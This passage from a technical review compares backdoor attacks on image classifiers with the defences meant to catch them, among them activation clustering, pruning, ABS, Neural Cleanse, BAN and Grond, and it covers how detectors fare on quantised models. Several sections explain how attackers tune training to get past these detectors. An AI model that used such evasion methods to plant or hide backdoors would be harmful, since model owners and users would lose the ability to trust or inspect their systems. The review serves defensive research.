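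They did not test overwriting, but it would probably be effective. Each of the 32 numbers depends on a small group of pixels, and randomising their last bits shifts it slightly. If this changed each digit with a probability of only 10%, all 32 would survive in about 3% of pictures. The attacker's method for surviving JPEG compression would also work less well. JPEG gives the same result each time, so the attacker can check in advance whether a trigger survives, but random bits differ for every picture. At best, the attacker could look for pixel changes that survive most random draws. Setting the low-order bits to zero would not give the defender this unpredictability, because the attacker can repeat the operation exactly.

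### Keeping the activations ordinary

Strongly raised activations can reveal a backdoor, so some attackers try to avoid them. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) describes a method that trains the network to represent triggered pictures much like clean ones. For each picture, a second network computes a separate trigger that changes less than 1% of the pixels by one level.

A trigger this small may be easier to overwrite. In a CIFAR-10 image, 1% is about 10 pixels, or 30 colour values. If each value changes by one level, the trigger adds about 5.5 levels to the output of a simple neuron whose weights match it, scaled as before. Overwriting the lowest bit adds a random error of 0.7 levels, which would leave the trigger detectable, but overwriting the lowest four adds 6.5, more than the trigger adds. An amplified L2 trigger of size 5 gives the same kind of neuron a signal nearly 60 times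 as strong as the small trigger does.

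## How amplified neurons give the backdoor away

An amplified trigger depends on a small number of neurons rather than on the low-order bits. Wang and colleagues argue that these neurons respond far more strongly than the rest when the trigger is present, so a defender can find the backdoor by examining the network instead of cleaning the images. They recommend activation clustering to detect the backdoor and neuron pruning to suppress it. They did not try either method on the trigger designed by Li and colleagues, who tested it only against Neural Cleanse.

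### How unusual the chosen neuron is

Li and colleagues' measurements make the objection less certain. Their L2 trigger raised the chosen neuron's average activation from 0.22 to 0.63, but that neuron has the largest weight for the target class, so genuine pictures of that class probably activate it too. In CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the test images. If the neuron responded only to the target class, that class's images would need an average activation of about 2.2 to produce the overall 0.22. That case is extreme, but a triggered picture could well activate the neuron less than an ordinary picture of the target class does.

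Whether an activation looks abnormal therefore depends on what the defender compares it with, and that depends on what the defender has:

| Defence | What it examines | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Activations of the training images | The model and its training set, including the poisoned images |
| Pruning | Neurons that clean images hardly use | The model and some clean images |
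| Artificial brain stimulation | The effect of exciting one neuron at a time | The model and some clean images |
| Neural Cleanse | The smallest patch that produces each class | The model and some correctly labelled clean images |

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering suits a trainer who has collected pictures from the internet, but it is less useful to a customer who outsourced the training, because the customer never sees the poisoned copy of the data.

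The defender runs every training image through the model and records the activations in a hidden layer, usually the penultimate one. Suppose a universal attack on CIFAR-10 has "dog" as its target class and a poisoning rate of 5%. The images labelled "dog" then include 5,000 from the original class and about 2,630 triggered ones. The model classifies both groups as "dog" but relies on different features for each, so their activations may differ.

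The program reduces each image's activations from many numbers (512 in a ResNet-18) to a few. It then splits the images of each class into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns every image to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its group. K-means produces two groups even in a clean class, so the program needs a rule for deciding whether one is poisoned. It can treat the smaller group as poisoned, check whether that group is unusually small, check whether a group lies closer to another class than to its own, or measure how cleanly the two groups separate.

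Wang and colleagues tested the method on their own random pattern. On CIFAR-10, most versions detected fewer than 3% of the triggered images. The versions that measured separation detected all the triggered images, but also flagged 70% to 100% of the clean ones.

On Belgian traffic signs, the best version caught 42% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure, but it might still be useful to someone training a model. In a training set with 228 poisoned images and about 4,340 clean ones, it would flag about 96 poisoned images and 48 clean ones at those rates, enough for someone who looked through them to notice the false labels.

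A trigger that mainly affects one neuron may not be easier to catch this way. K-means compares all 512 activations together, so ordinary differences in the other 511 could hide a change of 0.4 in one. Retraining may also make other neurons respond to the trigger, which would help the defender, but Li and colleagues measured only the neuron they chose.

### Pruning

To prune a network, the defender runs clean pictures through it and averages each neuron's activation in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes the least active neurons first, assuming that neurons clean pictures barely activate may serve only the backdoor. Pruning stops when accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points. A version called fine-pruning then briefly retrains the network on clean pictures.

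Removing the least active neurons first may not work well against the amplified trigger. The neuron that Li and colleagues chose helps the model recognise the target class, so it is unlikely to be among the least active, and removing it could make the model worse at recognising that class.

Pruning also did little against the random pattern used by Wang and colleagues:

| Data | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Loss of clean accuracy |
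|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.76% | 74.26% | 4.13 points |
| Belgian traffic signs | 99.13% | 95.37% | 4.43 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.28% | 97.83% | 4.09 points |

The MNIST model was a small fully connected network, and the other two were ResNet-18s. On the traffic signs, the defence reduced clean accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success rate.

### Artificial brain stimulation

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) tests a network for backdoors using only clean pictures. The defender feeds these to the network, sets one neuron at a time to different activation levels and watches the class scores. If exciting a single neuron makes the same class win whatever the picture shows, that neuron is suspect. ABS then computes a pattern that excites the neuron, much as the attacker computes an amplified trigger, and measures how often the pattern produces that class.

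ABS looks well suited to a trigger that relies on a single neuron. Li and colleagues describe ABS but do not report testing it.

A clean network also has influential neurons, so the recovered pattern indicates a backdoor only if it succeeds clearly more often than it would on a clean model. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at a gap of five percentage points. With their random pattern, the gap was zero on MNIST and 1.8 points on the Belgian signs. On CIFAR-10, ABS recovered a pattern that worked 34.16% of the time on the backdoored model and 24.83% on a clean one, a large enough gap to reveal the backdoor.

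They then adapted the attack by training the model for another 30 epochs on a mixture in which 5% of the pictures had the real trigger and the target label, 47.5% had the pattern ABS had found and their correct labels, and 47.5% were clean. This taught the model to ignore the pattern from ABS. The best recovered pattern now worked only 18.26% of the time, less often than on the clean model, while the real trigger's success rate rose from 91.51% to 98.88%. Clean accuracy fell from 90.26% to 87.98%. The attacker has to control the training and run ABS in advance, and a dishonest training provider can do both.

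### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, considered searching a network's internal activations for anomalies and decided against it, because they thought it would be hard to find a rule that works for different networks. Their method searches for the trigger from the outside. For each class *t*, it looks for a mask *m* and a pattern Δ that minimise

loss(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ), *t*) + λ Σ *m*

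over a set of clean pictures *x*. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the pattern replaces the picture there. The first term is small when the network *f* assigns the altered pictures to class *t*. The second penalises large patches. The result is roughly the smallest patch that turns pictures of every other class into class *t*.

Making a clean network assign images to a chosen class usually takes a large patch. A universal backdoor provides a shortcut, so the patch for the target class needs to be no larger than the attacker's trigger. The program therefore looks for a class whose patch is much smaller than the others'. It calculates how far each patch's size is from the median, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of all the distances. The constant makes the result, called the anomaly index, comparable to a number of standard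 deviations. The program flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its anomaly index exceeds 2.

Suppose five classes need patches of 40, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90 and the median distance from it is 10. The first class is 50 pixels from the median, so its index is 50 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 3.4, and the program flags it.

The defender can use the recovered patch to find and remove the neurons it excites, or retrain the network on correctly labelled pictures that carry the patch. The method assumes that most classes have no backdoor, and its basic version also assumes that the trigger works on pictures from every class other than the target.

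### Neural Cleanse on traffic signs

Li and colleagues tested both assumptions on German traffic signs. They began with universal attacks on class 28, with a poisoning rate of 10% of the enlarged training set:

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible square, 4 by 4 pixels | 96.78% | 98.50% | 28, 12, 2 |
| L2 version, size 1 | 94.45% | 91.92% | 28 |
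| L0 version, 16 pixels | 96.84% | 95.55% | 0, 28 |
| L∞ version, size 0.1 | 96.68% | 98.57% | 11, 28 |

Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class every time, along with up to two classes that were not targets. Li and colleagues did not test the hidden text in a universal attack.

They then tried single-pair attacks from class 4 to class 7, using the hidden text and the three optimised triggers. The smallest patch for class 7 still had to convert pictures from every class, so a backdoor that worked only on class 4 didn't make it unusually small. Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0 and 1 for the L0 version and classes 0, 1 and 2 for the others, but never class 7.

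Li and colleagues describe this as evading the defence, but a customer who rejects any model with a flagged class would have rejected all four. The error matters more to someone who wants to repair the model, because the recovered patches belong to the wrong classes. The defence flagged the same few classes regardless of the trigger, which suggests that those classes have small patches in this network even without a backdoor. Li and colleagues don't report testing a clean model, which would have settled this.

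In the models with a backdoor for each of the 43 classes, every class had a shortcut, so none stood out. The highest anomaly index for each version was below the threshold of 2: 1.80 for L2, 1.57 for L∞, 1.37 for the text version and 1.22 for L0. The L2 version's success rate averaged 99.80%. The accuracy and success rates given for the L0 and L∞ versions are identical to those of the earlier universal attacks, which looks like a copying error.

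A defender with a clean model of the same design might still notice that all the patches are unusually small. Li and colleagues assume that the defender has no such model, which is realistic for someone who paid a provider to train their model.

Wang and colleagues also report that Neural Cleanse failed to detect their random pattern on CIFAR-10. The target class, dogs, had an index of only 0.27. Airplanes scored 8.90 and cars 3.24, but the program discarded them because their patches were larger than the median. The patch sizes, which range from 0.0003 to 0.0036, are suspiciously small, though. Even if they are averages over the picture's 1,024 pixels, the median patch covers only about half a pixel, which should not be enough to change the class of nearly every picture. The search may therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

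### Two groups of values in one neuron

Later methods do examine the neurons directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, studied pre-activations, the values that neurons compute before applying the non-linear function. For an ordinary neuron, these values roughly follow a normal distribution, and adding the trigger hardly changes it. In a backdoor neuron, clean and triggered pictures form two separate groups. If a share ρ of the training set carries the trigger, the neuron's values follow the mixture

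(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ′, σ′²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance for clean pictures, and μ′ and σ′² are those for triggered ones.

A defender who has the poisoned training set can measure this mixture by rescaling each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and calculating their differential entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is. For a given variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a mixture of two groups has lower entropy. The defender then removes neurons whose entropy is far below their layer's average.

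A defender who has only the finished model can use a trace left by training. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each neuron's values over the training images. Poisoned images affect these stored figures. The defender runs a small set of clean pictures through the network, calculates the same figures and compares the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree:

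log(*s*′ / *s*) + (*s*² + (*u* − *u*′)²) / (2*s*′²) − ½

Here *u* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation on the clean pictures, and *u*′ and *s*′ are the stored ones. A calculation for a neuron with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, and the same spread on triggered ones, shows how much the result depends on the attack:

| Share of training set poisoned | Mean on triggered pictures | Stored mean | Stored variance | Divergence |
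|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.20 | 1.76 | 0.078 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.0017 |
| 0.4% | 4 | 0.016 | 1.06 | 0.0011 |

The last row uses the poisoning rate from the single-pair attack on CIFAR-10, in which Li and colleagues hid text in 200 images. At that rate, even a neuron that responds strongly to the trigger leaves only about a seventieth of the trace it would leave at a 5% poisoning rate, and a small sample of clean images could produce differences of that size by chance.

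Zheng and colleagues state that their methods work only if the two groups separate. They did not evaluate attacks that alter the weights directly. LoneNeuron, for example, adds its neuron without training on triggered pictures, so the stored figures would not show it.

### Disturbing the weights

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs the model and a set of clean pictures 1% the size of the training set. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ, where δ is a small number, and adjusts the neuron's constant in a similar way. An optimiser chooses the adjustments that cause the most mistakes on the clean pictures. In a backdoored network, many of these mistakes fall into the target class because the adjustments activate the backdoor, whereas in a clean network they spread over many classes.

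The results varied from run to run, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They compute a mask that separates the penultimate layer's outputs into a part the network needs for correct answers and a remainder. They then classify the clean pictures using the disturbed weights and only the remainder. If the answers concentrate on one class, the method flags the model.

For each attack, they trained 60 CIFAR-10 models, 20 with each of three network designs. They also tested two ways of removing the backdoor from a ResNet-18. The first was ordinary retraining on clean pictures. The second also used the disturbed weights during retraining, so that the model learned to answer correctly despite them. The last two columns give the attack success rates afterwards.

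| Attack | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by BAN | After ordinary retraining | After retraining with BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, visible patch | 56 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 87.81% | 1.97% |
| Blend, second picture mixed in | 59 of 60 | 55 of 60 | 99.99% | 4.10% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 34 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 1.10% | 0.91% |
| IAD, different trigger per picture | 0 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 0.46% | 1.48% |
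| BppAttack, fewer shades | 9 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 4.46% | 2.58% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 60 clean models. Retraining with BAN lowered average clean accuracy from 93.80% to 92.43%. Xu and colleagues did not test hidden text or the amplified triggers, so these results support Wang and colleagues' objection only indirectly.

### Faint in the picture, strong in the network

Ordinary retraining removed the WaNet and BppAttack backdoors, whose triggers are hard to see, but hardly affected the two older attacks with more visible triggers. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 12 attacks in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025). They suggest that a trigger that barely changes the pixels has to produce a strong response inside the network to outweigh the rest of the picture. If they are right, that strong response makes a less visible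 trigger easier to find in the model.

Researchers compared each neuron's output on the same pictures with and without the trigger. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons changed much more than the others. For each of ten attacks, removing those neurons disabled the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. A defender can't use this test directly because it requires the trigger, but other methods find many of the same neurons without it. One, CLP, needs no pictures. It calculates from the weights how strongly each channel could react to a change in its input, then removes the most sensitive channels. Another, FT-SAM, retrains the network in a way that reduces unusually large weights.

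Each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one defence of this kind on CIFAR-10, with its success rate falling below 60%. The attacks did not include the random pattern used by Wang and colleagues, so that pattern's resistance to the older pruning method doesn't show that it would survive the newer ones.

### Spreading the backdoor out

Xu, Koffas and colleagues designed an attack called Grond to avoid these traces. Its trigger is a fixed additive pattern that changes each CIFAR-10 pixel value by at most 8 levels. The attacker uses a separate clean network to compute this pattern so that it pushes images of any class towards the target class. The attacker then adds it only to training images already in the target class, so all the labels stay correct. Random noise with the same limit, used the same way, succeeded only 1.28% of the time, because the network could already classify those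 images without it.

After each training epoch, the attacker calculates the sensitivity of every channel, as CLP does, and replaces the weights of unusually sensitive channels with the average for their layer. The network then has to learn the backdoor again without relying on those channels. Over many epochs, the backdoor spreads across more neurons, each of which contributes less to it.

The next table compares Grond with BppAttack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned in both cases.

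| Defence | Attack success rate, BppAttack | Attack success rate, Grond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.93% | 98.04% |
| Fine-pruning | 18.89% | 99.73% |
| CLP | 1.89% | 87.89% |
| Ordinary retraining | 3.40% | 94.28% |
| FT-SAM | 1.00% | 80.07% |

Grond's clean accuracy was 93.43% before any defence. Neural Cleanse flagged 5 of 20 models at this poisoning rate and 1 of 20 at 0.5%. Even a defender who knew Grond's trigger could not remove the backdoor by pruning the neurons that responded most to it without also reducing clean accuracy. The study's 17 defences did not include BAN.

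Because the labels stay correct, the poisoned pictures all come from the target class, so poisoning 5% of the training set takes 2,500 pictures, or half of that class. The attack still succeeded 92.91% of the time with 250 poisoned pictures. But the attacker must control training to keep replacing the weights, so someone who only supplies poisoned pictures cannot use this method.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues also added the replacement step to other attacks and tested them against a pruning defence. The step helped BadNets and Blend considerably, but WaNet, IAD and BppAttack only slightly. The researchers suspect that triggers which change the picture so little need prominent neurons. An amplified trigger that relies on a single neuron might have the same problem, but nobody appears to have tried adding the replacement step to one.

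Attackers can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoored model that Neural Cleanse and two other detectors could barely distinguish from a clean one.

### Checking a compressed model

Many companies quantise a model before using it, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. The images keep their colour depth. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether backdoor defences still work on quantised models. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs with a visible white square as the trigger, then ran five detectors on each: Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, STRIP, a check for dormant neurons based on fine-pruning, and spectral signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in the activations.

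| Weights | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate, traffic signs | Detectors that found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 99.8% | 99.4% | Neural Cleanse, on both |
| 8 bits | 99.8% | 99.4% | None |
| 4 bits | 91.0% | 99.3% | Neural Cleanse, on traffic signs only |

Four of the five detectors missed even this visible trigger at full precision, and Pandey and Ye, who used standard settings, acknowledge that tuning might have helped. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how quantisation affects those four.

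On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a patch of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. With 8-bit weights, the patch size was exactly 27.9 for every class, so none stood out. Pandey and Ye think that rounding the weights creates flat regions where the optimiser gets no useful direction.

The software may be a simpler explanation for the identical patch sizes. The PyTorch function they used normally converts only fully connected layers, and ResNet-18 has only one, at the end. Layers converted this way generally do not pass gradients back. Without a gradient from the class scores, the optimiser would respond only to the size penalty and shrink every patch equally. The 4-bit test rounded the weights much more coarsely but did its calculations at full precision, and Neural Cleanse still worked on the traffic signs. It failed on CIFAR-10, where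 4-bit weights had cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%.

If this explanation is right, a defender who receives only an 8-bit model could convert the stored weights back to ordinary numbers before searching for a trigger. Pandey and Ye recommend running the detectors before quantising, but they also cite research on backdoors that start working only after quantisation. A defender would therefore have to test both versions of the model.
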